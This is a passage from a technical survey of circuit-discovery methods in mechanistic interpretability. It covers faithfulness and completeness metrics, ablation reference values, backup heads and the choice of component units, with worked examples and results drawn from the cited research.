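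Nobody can settle the question by testing every subset of components, because there are too many. GPT-2 small would require 16.8 million runs per prompt for its 24 attention and MLP layers, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for its 144 heads.

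## Running only the selected components: faithfulness as circuits grow

Adding up contributions shows what each component wrote while the whole model was running. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour a circuit can produce with everything outside it ablated.

### Calculating the score

Let $m(M)$ be the average margin of the full model, $m(C)$ the margin with only circuit $C$ active, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin with every component ablated. The usual formula is

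$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

Researchers usually test a series of circuits of increasing size. They rank the components, for example by a gradient-based estimate of how much replacing each one's output would change the margin. They keep the top $k$ components, set the outputs of the others to a reference value, and rerun the model. The kept components compute new outputs from the altered residual stream, so the result can differ from the sum of their original contributions. Repeating this for larger values of $k$ gives a curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

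For example, suppose a model has four components, A, B, C and D, and a margin of 3.0. The researcher ablates a component by replacing its output with its output on a counterfactual prompt, where the rival token is the right answer. With all four ablated, the margin is −3.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the components in this example don't interact. Restoring A raises the margin by 4.2, B by 3.6 and C by 1.2, while restoring D lowers it by 3.0.

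| Components kept | Margin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| A | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| A, B and C | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| A, B, C and D | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The circuit of A, B and C has a score of 1.5 because it leaves out D, which lowers the margin for the right answer. The circuit's margin is twice the full model's. It is as inaccurate a description of the model as a circuit with a score of 0.5.

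The baseline also affects what a score means. In this example, a score of 0.5 means that the margin is zero, so the two tokens are equally likely. If the researcher had used averages as the reference value and the baseline margin had been zero, a score of 0.5 would have meant that half of the original margin remained.

The best-known early score is for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's 26 heads, replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, and found that the margin fell by 0.46 from 3.56. They reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. That percentage is a ratio of margins with no ablated baseline subtracted, so it isn't directly comparable with scores from the formula above.

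### Summarising a curve in one number

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, has become a standard test for methods that find circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes its scoring. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark tests circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges (the connections between components), and replaces everything outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual prompt.

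It summarises the resulting curve with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, with circuit size measured as a fraction of the model, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant score of 1, and lower is better.

The two scores can favour different rankings of the same components. In the four-component example, a researcher could rank by signed effect, which puts D last, or by absolute effect, which puts D ahead of C. Drawing straight lines between the points on the curve, and averaging the absolute gaps from 1 in the same way, gives these results:

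| Ranking | Scores at sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Area under the curve | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, B, C, D | 0.7, 1.3, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Absolute: A, B, D, C | 0.7, 1.3, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The signed ranking has the larger area because it adds the component that opposes the answer later, but the absolute ranking stays closer to the full model's behaviour. Arad and colleagues suggest using the area to find circuits that make the model perform well, and the distance to explain everything the model does on a task, including behaviour that hurts its performance.

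Published scores show how much the two goals differ. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, one gradient-based method had an area of 3.20 and a distance of 0.04. A curve that averages 3.20 can't also stay within about 0.04 of 1, so the method must have selected different edges for each score. One entry in the competition, whose distance scores were among the best, combined the two approaches. It chose a fixed share of its edges from those with the most positive effects and the rest by absolute size.

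*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of the area score. The first is that the margin has no upper limit, so scores far above 1 at some sizes can offset scores below 1 at others. In the example, none of the signed ranking's partial circuits matches the model, yet its area is exactly 1.00, the same as for a ranking whose circuits match the model at every size.

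The second criticism is that large circuits dominate the area. The benchmark tests many small sizes, but it computes the area on a linear scale, where the range from 0.1% to 5% of the edges takes up less than a twentieth of the axis. Suppose one method reaches a score of 1 with 0.1% of the edges, and another stays at 0 up to 2% and reaches 1 only at 5%. If we include the full model as a tenth size, as Arora and colleagues do, the two methods' areas are 0.999 and 0.965. The second method needs fifty times as many edges to reach a score of 1, but its area is only 3% smaller.

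A random ranking gets about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from roughly 0 with half the edges to 1 with the whole model. Arad and colleagues report distances between 0.68 and 0.75 for random circuits in the four language models, which fits this explanation.

Arora and colleagues propose a score they call compactness. At each circuit size, they measure the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one. They then average over a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. This share can't exceed 1, so an excess on one prompt can't make up for a failure on another. If the two methods in the last example went from always wrong to always right at the sizes given there, their compactness would be 1.00 and 0.50. However, compactness misses partial effects too small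 to change which answer has the higher logit.

Their own method topped the benchmark's leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking by gradient descent, repeatedly picking a random circuit size and adjusting the ranking to increase the circuit's margin. The high average is good evidence that the method finds components that favour the right answer. But circuits with scores that high behave very differently from the original model, so we can't use the leaderboard to judge which method explains the model best.

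### What an average over prompts can hide

A circuit's score on a single prompt can be extreme even when its error is small. Suppose the full model's margin is 4.0 above the ablated baseline on one prompt and 0.1 above it on another. A circuit that reaches 3.6 and 0.5 is off by 0.4 both times, but its scores are 0.9 and 5.0. Averaging the scores gives 2.95. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's average margin gives a perfect 1.0, because the two errors cancel.

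Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extreme scores tend to occur on prompts where the model's own behaviour is weak, and they consider most of these scores harmless. The 5.0 in the example supports their view, since the circuit did no worse on that prompt than on the other. The example also shows that a good average doesn't guarantee a good match on individual prompts.

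An average can also combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal proportions and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the model's edges. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then must say what a particular box contains.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
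|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

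The same problem can arise within what a researcher would consider one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a circuit for each variant. The circuits could be swapped with little loss in performance in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses almost entirely different edges for two groups of sentence templates that test the same subject-verb agreement rule.

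### How the reference value changes the result

To run a circuit alone, the researcher has to replace the outputs of hundreds or thousands of other components at once. Replacing one head's output with a slightly unsuitable reference value might cause little error, but the errors add up over a thousand replacements.

Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B labels sentences after seeing labelled examples. They kept the outputs of the heads they had identified and replaced those of all the others, but only at the final position, where the model predicts the label. The model processed the example sentences and their labels as usual. The test therefore shows only whether the chosen heads can retrieve a label after the full model has processed the examples.

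The first test kept 67 heads and replaced the rest with their averages over ordinary text. The circuit's margin was about −0.8, no better than with a random set of heads or none at all. These averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages taken over the task's own prompts. With about a thousand heads replaced this way, the residual stream was probably so unlike the later layers' normal input that no set of heads could have worked.

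They then took the reference values from other prompts of the same kind with the same pair of labels. They also added 12 heads they had found by ablating heads one at a time, for a total of 79 of the model's 1,152. The margins below are for labels that are rare words and for arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Those in the last five rows follow from the changes Gao and Gao report.

| Heads kept at the final position | Reference value | Margin, rare words | Margin, symbols |
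|---|---|---|---|
| All | None needed | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 67 chosen heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| 67 random heads | Average over ordinary text | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| None | Average over ordinary text | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| 79 chosen heads | Matching prompt | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| About 79 random heads | Matching prompt | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | Matching prompt | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 chosen heads | Matching prompt | 2.40 | 1.44 |
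| 189 random heads | Matching prompt | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Gao and Gao describe the 79-head circuit as keeping about 60% of the margin. The faithfulness formula, which subtracts the margin with no heads, gives 0.51 for rare words and 0.59 for symbols. Random sets of similar size score close to zero, so the choice of heads clearly matters when faithfulness is measured against a suitable reference value.

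The 189-head circuit includes 110 more heads, which Gao and Gao found using prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". Its margin is more than twice that of the full model, and the formula gives scores of about 2.3. The later-layer heads left out of the circuit mostly work against the right label, so removing them increases the margin. Circuits in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B also had larger margins than the full models. These results are good evidence that the chosen heads are enough to retrieve the label from an intact prompt, but they also show that the circuits omit much of what reduces the full model's margin.

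Even a reference value from the right kind of prompt can give a misleading result. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took the reference from the next prompt in their data file. For the symbol labels, this was the same list of sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replaced heads still carried information about the right answer. The 79-head circuit's margin appeared to be 0.49 above the full model's, but with a properly matched prompt it was 0.28 below. In another part of their data, the next prompt had the same two labels swapped, so the same mistake inserted evidence for the wrong answer.

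Replacing the omitted heads' activations with averages can also give different results from replacing them with activations from individual prompts, even when both come from the right data, because a single prompt inserts evidence for its own answer. In Gao and Gao's data, that answer is the other label about half the time. The choice of replacement matters little if the omitted heads carry no evidence about the answer. When the labels are meaningful words, many of these heads do carry such evidence, and the circuit's margin was 0.5 to 0.9 lower with individual prompts than with averages.

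Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of a model can greatly change a circuit's score. They concluded that scores reflect those choices as well as the circuit itself. Gao and Gao's results are an extreme case because the reference value determined whether the test could distinguish the chosen heads from random ones.

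### Searching for sets instead of ranking components

Even with a good reference value, a ranking based on single ablations can miss heads that compensate for each other. An alternative is to test sets of components together.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, a preprint from February 2026, compared both approaches on a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of numbers. The model writes the formula one token at a time, and they looked for the heads and feed-forward layers that lead it to write a particular operator, such as "log" or "sin". Their search generates many candidate circuits at random, and scores each one by its size plus a penalty if it performs too poorly. It then generates new candidates that resemble the best ones. After this, they try removing components one by one to see whether the circuit can be smaller.

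Van Breda and Acar also ranked components by patching them one at a time. With this ranking, they needed almost all of the components to reproduce the model's behaviour. They call the ranking method "direct logit attribution" and conclude that it mostly finds correlations. Most other research uses that name for the projection method, which involves no patching. Their result is therefore evidence against ranking components by intervening on each one separately, but it provides little evidence about projection.

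The circuits they found also depended on the measure of success and the reference values. The full model ranked "log" first in 31% of the test cases where it was the right operator. A circuit of 50 components, selected for accuracy with averages as the reference values, ranked it first in 66%. When they selected for the operator's normalised logit score instead, they found a circuit of 47 components that kept about three quarters of the full model's score (0.23 against 0.31). This circuit never ranked "log" first but placed it in the top two 96% of the time. The circuit selected for accuracy grew from 50 to 84 components when they replaced the averages with values from altered formulas.

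### The smallest set that produces one token

The circuits described so far had to work across many prompts. Oskin looked for much smaller sets of components that only need to preserve a single prediction in his GPT-2-style model. He kept a set of neurons and attention channels at the position where the model makes the prediction, zeroed all the others there, and let the kept components recompute their outputs. The set is sufficient if the model still predicts the same token.

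Keeping only the components with the largest contributions rarely works. In one test, Oskin kept a prediction's main contributors, a median of 57 components, and removed everything else at that position. The margin fell by a median of 10.8 logits, evidently because the main contributors needed input from components that Oskin had removed. Keeping the same number of random components was far worse, with a fall of 36.2 logits.

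His search is designed to restore that input. It has three steps:

1. Start with the shortest list of top contributors whose removal from the full model changes the prediction. If no such list exists, start with the components that supply 90% of the net contribution.
2. If the kept set doesn't produce the token, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its value in the full model. Add the components that supply its input, strongest first, until it recovers. Repeat until the model predicts the right token.
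3. Measure the margin with each member removed in turn. Drop as many of the least important members as possible without losing the token, and repeat until every remaining member is necessary.

Oskin ran this on 150 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. In 12% of them, the model predicted the same token even with every component at the position set to zero, leaving only the embedding. He excluded these because any set would have passed the test. He also excluded predictions where the search reached its limit without finding a sufficient set. For the remaining 115, the median set had 8 of the 46,080 components.

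He checked in several ways that these sets were special:

- Eight random components never produced the right token in any of the 115 cases.
- The eight components with the largest contributions produced it in 7% of cases.
- When the search failed, it had usually added hundreds of components, with an average of 489, so a large set isn't enough by itself.
- When Oskin kept the same set at a position in a different text, where the full model predicted another token, it produced the original token only 7% of the time. The sets therefore don't just produce a fixed word regardless of context.

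One of the larger sets has 18 components and predicts "have" after "When everything is going well then you just". An attention channel near the start of the network feeds into a neuron in the second-to-last layer, which feeds into a neuron in the last layer that promotes "have" more than any other token. The early channel is the only one of the 18 whose removal from the full model changes the prediction. It is also the largest direct contributor to the prediction, even though "have" isn't among the 999 tokens it promotes most.

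The sets are not unique. Oskin repeated the search from random starting sets and succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% from the usual starting point. The median set size was six in both cases. He compared the two sets for each prediction by dividing the number of components they shared by the number that appeared in either. The result was 0.31, which for two sets of six means about three shared components. Random sets would have overlapped by 0.0004. About half of the pairs shared at least half of their members, but a fifth shared none. For many predictions, then, several small sets can each produce the token, and finding one doesn't establish that the model relies on that set.

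Oskin also tested whether the result depends on using zeros. He fitted a linear map that predicts each layer's output from its input, and replaced the removed components with its predictions instead of zeros. With a simpler search, the median set had 18 components with the map and 16 with zeros. These figures exclude the quarter of cases in which the map alone gave the right token. The similar sizes make it less likely that small sets are a side effect of setting most of the position to zero, although Oskin acknowledges that the choice of reference value matters a great deal in such tests.

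In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, typical sets ranged from two to sixteen components, and the largest models had some of the smallest sets. But the search is harder in bigger models and sometimes runs out of time. These sizes are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller sets.

The figure of eight components applies to only one position in the text. The whole network runs normally at every earlier position, so the attention channels in the set can fetch information that thousands of other components helped to compute. The search also checks at every step whether the model still gives the known answer, so it can show that a small set exists but can't identify the set before the model has made its prediction.

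The standard for success is also lower than for faithfulness. A set passes if the right token has the highest logit, even if its margin is only a tiny fraction of the original. The eight components can produce the token when Oskin's test sets the other components to zero, but in the full model those other components supply about nine-tenths of the input to the typical neuron in a set.

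## What it means for a circuit to be complete

A circuit can produce the right answer on its own and still leave out components that the model uses. Oskin, for example, sometimes found two sets of components that were each sufficient for the same prediction but had no members in common. Researchers call an account that leaves nothing out "complete", but they use the word for several different properties.

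### Three properties with the same name

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the output. If $s_i$ is the score of component $i$ and $m_0$ is the margin at the method's starting point (often zero), this means

$$\sum_i s_i = m(M) - m_0.$$

Direct logit attribution has this property by construction. It is a fact about the scores and doesn't involve a circuit at all.

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the task. To test this, a researcher picks some subset $K$ of the circuit, ablates it in both the circuit and the full model, and compares the margins. The circuit $C$ passes if

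$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C.$$

In the subset test, the full model will do better than the circuit if a component outside the circuit makes up for the loss of $K$.

The removal test is simpler. The researcher ablates the entire circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and applies the faithfulness formula to what remains:

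$$f(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A score near 0 is good here because it means removing the circuit also removed the behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues report this score as completeness in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), while others call it a test of necessity.

Suppose a model has two interchangeable components, A and B. The margin is 1 when either or both are present and 0 when neither is. The other components have no effect on the task.

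| Test | Ideal result | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest gap in the subset test | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score after removing the circuit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but fails both of the other tests, because B takes over when A is removed. Attribution scores can't show which circuit is better. If A wrote the whole margin in the intact model, the scores are 1 and 0, and if both components contributed, they might be 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 1, so both are complete attributions.

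The subset test is stricter than the removal test, which it includes as the case where $K$ is the whole circuit. It also includes faithfulness as the case where $K$ is empty. Testing the subsets in between can reveal backups that those two cases miss. Suppose component A finds the right name, and either B or D can copy it to the output. The circuit {A, B} is faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour because D has nothing to copy. But if we ablate only B, the circuit's margin falls to 0 while the full model's stays at 1, because D still copies the name.

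### Minimality and the indirect-object circuit

The full model always passes the subset test when treated as its own circuit, so completeness is only informative alongside a limit on size. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask that a circuit be minimal, meaning it contains no components irrelevant to the task.

Removing components one at a time would be a poor test of this. The circuit {A, B} in the table works equally well without B, but dropping B would make it incomplete. A component $v$ should therefore count as relevant if its removal matters once some other subset is gone, that is, if

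$$\max_{K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}} \big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m\big(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})\big)\,\big|$$

is large. B passes, because removing it after A lowers the margin from 1 to 0. A component that does nothing for the task scores 0 whatever else the researcher removes.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that testing completeness and minimality both involve searching a space of circuits. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only some of them. The result depends on whether they pick typical subsets or look for ones that expose a gap. Wang and colleagues report that this circuit did much better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but failed the most challenging tests.

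The completeness claim also covers only attention heads. The model still did the task well when any single feed-forward layer except the first was removed, but it could no longer do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first were removed together. A search that removed one layer at a time would therefore have found almost nothing important in those eleven layers, even though the model needs them as a group.

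### What disappears when a circuit is removed

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use the removal test on circuits for single prompts, such as one multiple-choice exam question. They find ten candidate circuits, one from the question itself and up to nine from paraphrases, and keep the candidate that best matches the model on the original question. Their score is

$$1 - \min\big(\,|1 - f(C)|,\ 1\big),$$

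which treats a margin above the full model's as an error, just like a margin below it. On general-knowledge questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged about 0.6.

When Wu and Barez removed the circuit and ran everything else, the score on exam questions was only 0.1 to 0.2, about the same as for random circuits. They conclude that the model needs the circuits they found. But the scores after removal were equally low for weaker search methods, whose circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly, so this test did not distinguish good circuits from bad ones. The formula is also ambiguous, because the remainder would score 0 whether removing a circuit doubled the margin or eliminated it.

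Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, a preprint from October 2026, use a measure without this ambiguity. They call it kill:

$$\mathrm{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f(M \setminus C).$$

A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate component.

A circuit can also get a high kill score because it contains parts that the model needs for nearly everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check for this by removing the same circuit while the model does other tasks. They subtract the average damage to those tasks from the damage to the target task and call the result net. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing its circuits damaged the other tasks more, on average,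 than the intended one.

Self-repair makes it hard to find circuits with a high kill score by testing components separately. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, replacing the outputs of the name-mover heads lowered the margin by only 0.14, while replacing those of the backup name movers lowered it by 0.74, so a ranking based on these effects would put the backups first. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then repeated the measurement while holding some of the later components at their original values so that they could not compensate. Averaged over choices of which components to hold fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

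Their search method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of heads that matter together:

1. Give every head an adjustable weight that controls how likely it is to be drawn.
2. Draw several sets of heads, replace each set's outputs with those from an altered prompt, and measure how far the margin falls. Optionally, hold some later heads fixed.
3. Adjust the weights to favour the sets that caused larger falls.
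4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

A large set can include both a head and its backup, which reveals an effect that removing either one alone would miss. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that just happened to be in the same set. The final ranking combines the adjustments made throughout training.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of three models. They averaged their results over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes and gave no credit for values above 1, as in Arora and colleagues' compactness score.

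| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Replacing one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner performs about the same as the method that ignores interactions. The top row looks better, but the researchers picked the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each result, so some of its lead may be luck. Holding later heads fixed corrected the ranking of the name movers, but holding all eligible later heads fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

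Comparisons between versions of JuntaLearner give better evidence that interactions matter. Starting with large sets of heads gave better results than training on single heads from start to finish, in all three models and on all three measures. The method is also faster on the largest model, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for replacing heads one at a time.

The circuit that best preserves a behaviour may differ from the one whose removal best destroys it. Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking by ablating everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but Matryoshka Attribution had the higher faithfulness in eight.

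### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can also be incomplete because it omits components that cause the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) tests for this by separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. On the prompts the model gets wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer.

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. These are the results when the outputs of omitted components are replaced with averages:

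| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Best automatically found circuit | 99.1% | 41.7% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit answers correctly whenever it doesn't repeat the model's mistake. The 26-head circuit does this on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong. Its faithfulness of 0.956 doesn't reflect this difference, because the model gets less than 1% of the prompts wrong.

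Some of this disagreement might occur because the model's errors are close calls that a small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that had equally small margins. For one Llama-3.1 8B circuit tested on science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. But on the indirect-object task, the circuits still did worse on the model's errors after matching.

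Circuits sometimes reproduce a model's errors more often than its correct answers. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one circuit matched 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues next searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position for heads missing from the 26-head circuit. They favored additions that helped the circuit reproduce the model's errors while still matching its correct answers. The search added 63 combinations, more than twice as many as the original circuit contains. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers.

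The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. The loss is this large in absolute numbers because correct answers are so much more common. Adding similar numbers of random heads raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Shifting every answer towards the repeated name, by an amount chosen to lose the same number of correct answers, raised it only to 20%. The chosen heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

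Much of that information comes from the sentence's object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The object affects the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Feeding only the changed S-inhibition signal to the name-copying heads of the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

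The 26-head circuit thus includes the heads that write the wrong name but omits those that cause them to write it. The missing heads influence the answer when the rest of the model is intact, so they are not backups.

### Different circuits for different inputs

Researchers often find a different circuit when they change the prompts. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits for the indirect-object task, each with 500 connections. One came from a single prompt, five from other prompts of the same kind, and one from the average over 1,000 prompts. Only 66 connections appeared in all seven. Either the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, or the search picks different parts of a shared mechanism.

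Makou, Niu and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (preprint, June 2026). The prompt is a random sequence of words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model has to continue it. The researchers used words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They found three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. Their search deleted connections one at a time if removing them barely changed the model's output.

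In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared an average of 39% of the connections found in either, and circuits for words of different frequencies shared 37%. Repeating the search on similar data therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the word frequency did.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found for only one word-frequency condition were specialised for it, and found that they helped almost equally at every frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these connections to the core shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from their own condition and 73 points on words from the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only one point.

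In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits found with rarer words. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, the difference was reversed in four of the five models.

The tests can also detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and found with their method that the two circuits worked differently. Rai and colleagues' circuits for addition and entity binding are a natural example, since neither worked well on prompts for the other task.

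Such comparisons require circuits that work on their own prompts. In another experiment, Rai and colleagues used a fast gradient method to find circuits for variants of the indirect-object task. The circuit for ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, while a circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on them. These circuits are too weak to show whether the variants share a mechanism.

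The copying circuits also show how an incomplete circuit can pass the removal test. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.4% in the rest. But another search on the same task would have found a circuit with many different connections that worked about as well. As in the example with one name-finder and two copiers, the circuits probably share a core that the model needs for the task, so removing any of them removes that core. A subset test that ablated only the replaceable connections would probably reveal the other routes.

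How complete a circuit looks also depends on whether the researcher tests components or connections. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every selected component, including those the search deleted. Doing this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the core shared by all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B. An incomplete set of connections can therefore look almost complete when the researcher tests it as a set of components.

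### Whether to include dormant backups

Suppose that, in the example with interchangeable components, B does nothing while A is working. There are reasonable arguments for and against including B in a complete circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but it didn't cause the break. Similarly, the backup component B played no part in producing the answer, so an explanation of that answer doesn't need it. Including every possible backup could also make the circuit grow without a clear limit. Researchers who damage a model in enough ways may find many components that respond, and some of those responses may be artefacts of the damage.

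The argument for including B is that researchers also use circuits to predict what will happen when they change a model. If someone deletes A to stop a behaviour, the behaviour will continue, and only the circuit {A, B} predicts this. B might also produce the behaviour on ordinary prompts that the researcher hasn't tested, if A is weak on them.

Whether a circuit should include backup components depends on what the circuit is for. A circuit meant to explain a particular set of outputs can reasonably leave out a backup that is completely inactive on those prompts, but one used to predict the effects of an edit has to include it.

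But a researcher should show that a backup is dormant before leaving it out. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, replacing the outputs of the backup name movers in the otherwise intact model lowered the margin, so these heads were evidently contributing already. Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit as a separate group from the name movers, so a reader can see which heads they thought were active and which they thought were dormant.

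## The choice of unit: heads, neurons and learned features with error terms

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads, or 1,664 channels, since each head has 64 channels. Whether a few components account for a behaviour therefore depends on what the researcher counts as one component.

Heads are convenient units because there are few of them. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts, so we can know that a head matters on a prompt without knowing which role it played. Smaller units might have narrower roles, but there are infinitely many ways to divide a layer into them.

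### Rotating the coordinates

A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small adds a vector $m$ of 768 numbers to the residual stream. Leaving out the normalisation scale, its contribution to a margin is the dot product of $m$ with the readout direction $r$, which is a sum over coordinates:

$$r \cdot m = \sum_{i=1}^{768} r_i m_i.$$

We could treat each coordinate as a component. But if we rotate both vectors by the same rotation $Q$, the total stays the same, since $(Qr)\cdot(Qm) = r \cdot m$, while the individual terms change. Here is an example with four coordinates:

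| Axes | Layer's output | Readout direction | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Rotated | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

One large contribution has become four small ones. With 768 coordinates, a rotation could spread the same contribution over 768 terms of about 0.005 each. We could also point one axis along the readout direction, and that single coordinate would then carry the layer's entire contribution, whatever the layer wrote. Anyone who chooses the axes after choosing the readout direction can therefore always give a one-component account.

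The architecture does not favour any particular axes for the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we fold the normalisation's centring and gain into these matrices, we can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that computes the same function.

The channels of an attention head can also be rotated without changing the model's predictions, as long as the output matrix is adjusted to compensate. This works because the only step between computing the value vectors and multiplying by the output matrix is a weighted average, and rotating vectors before averaging them gives the same result as rotating their average. Oskin's smallest sets of components include attention channels, so the sizes of those sets might be different in a rotated model.

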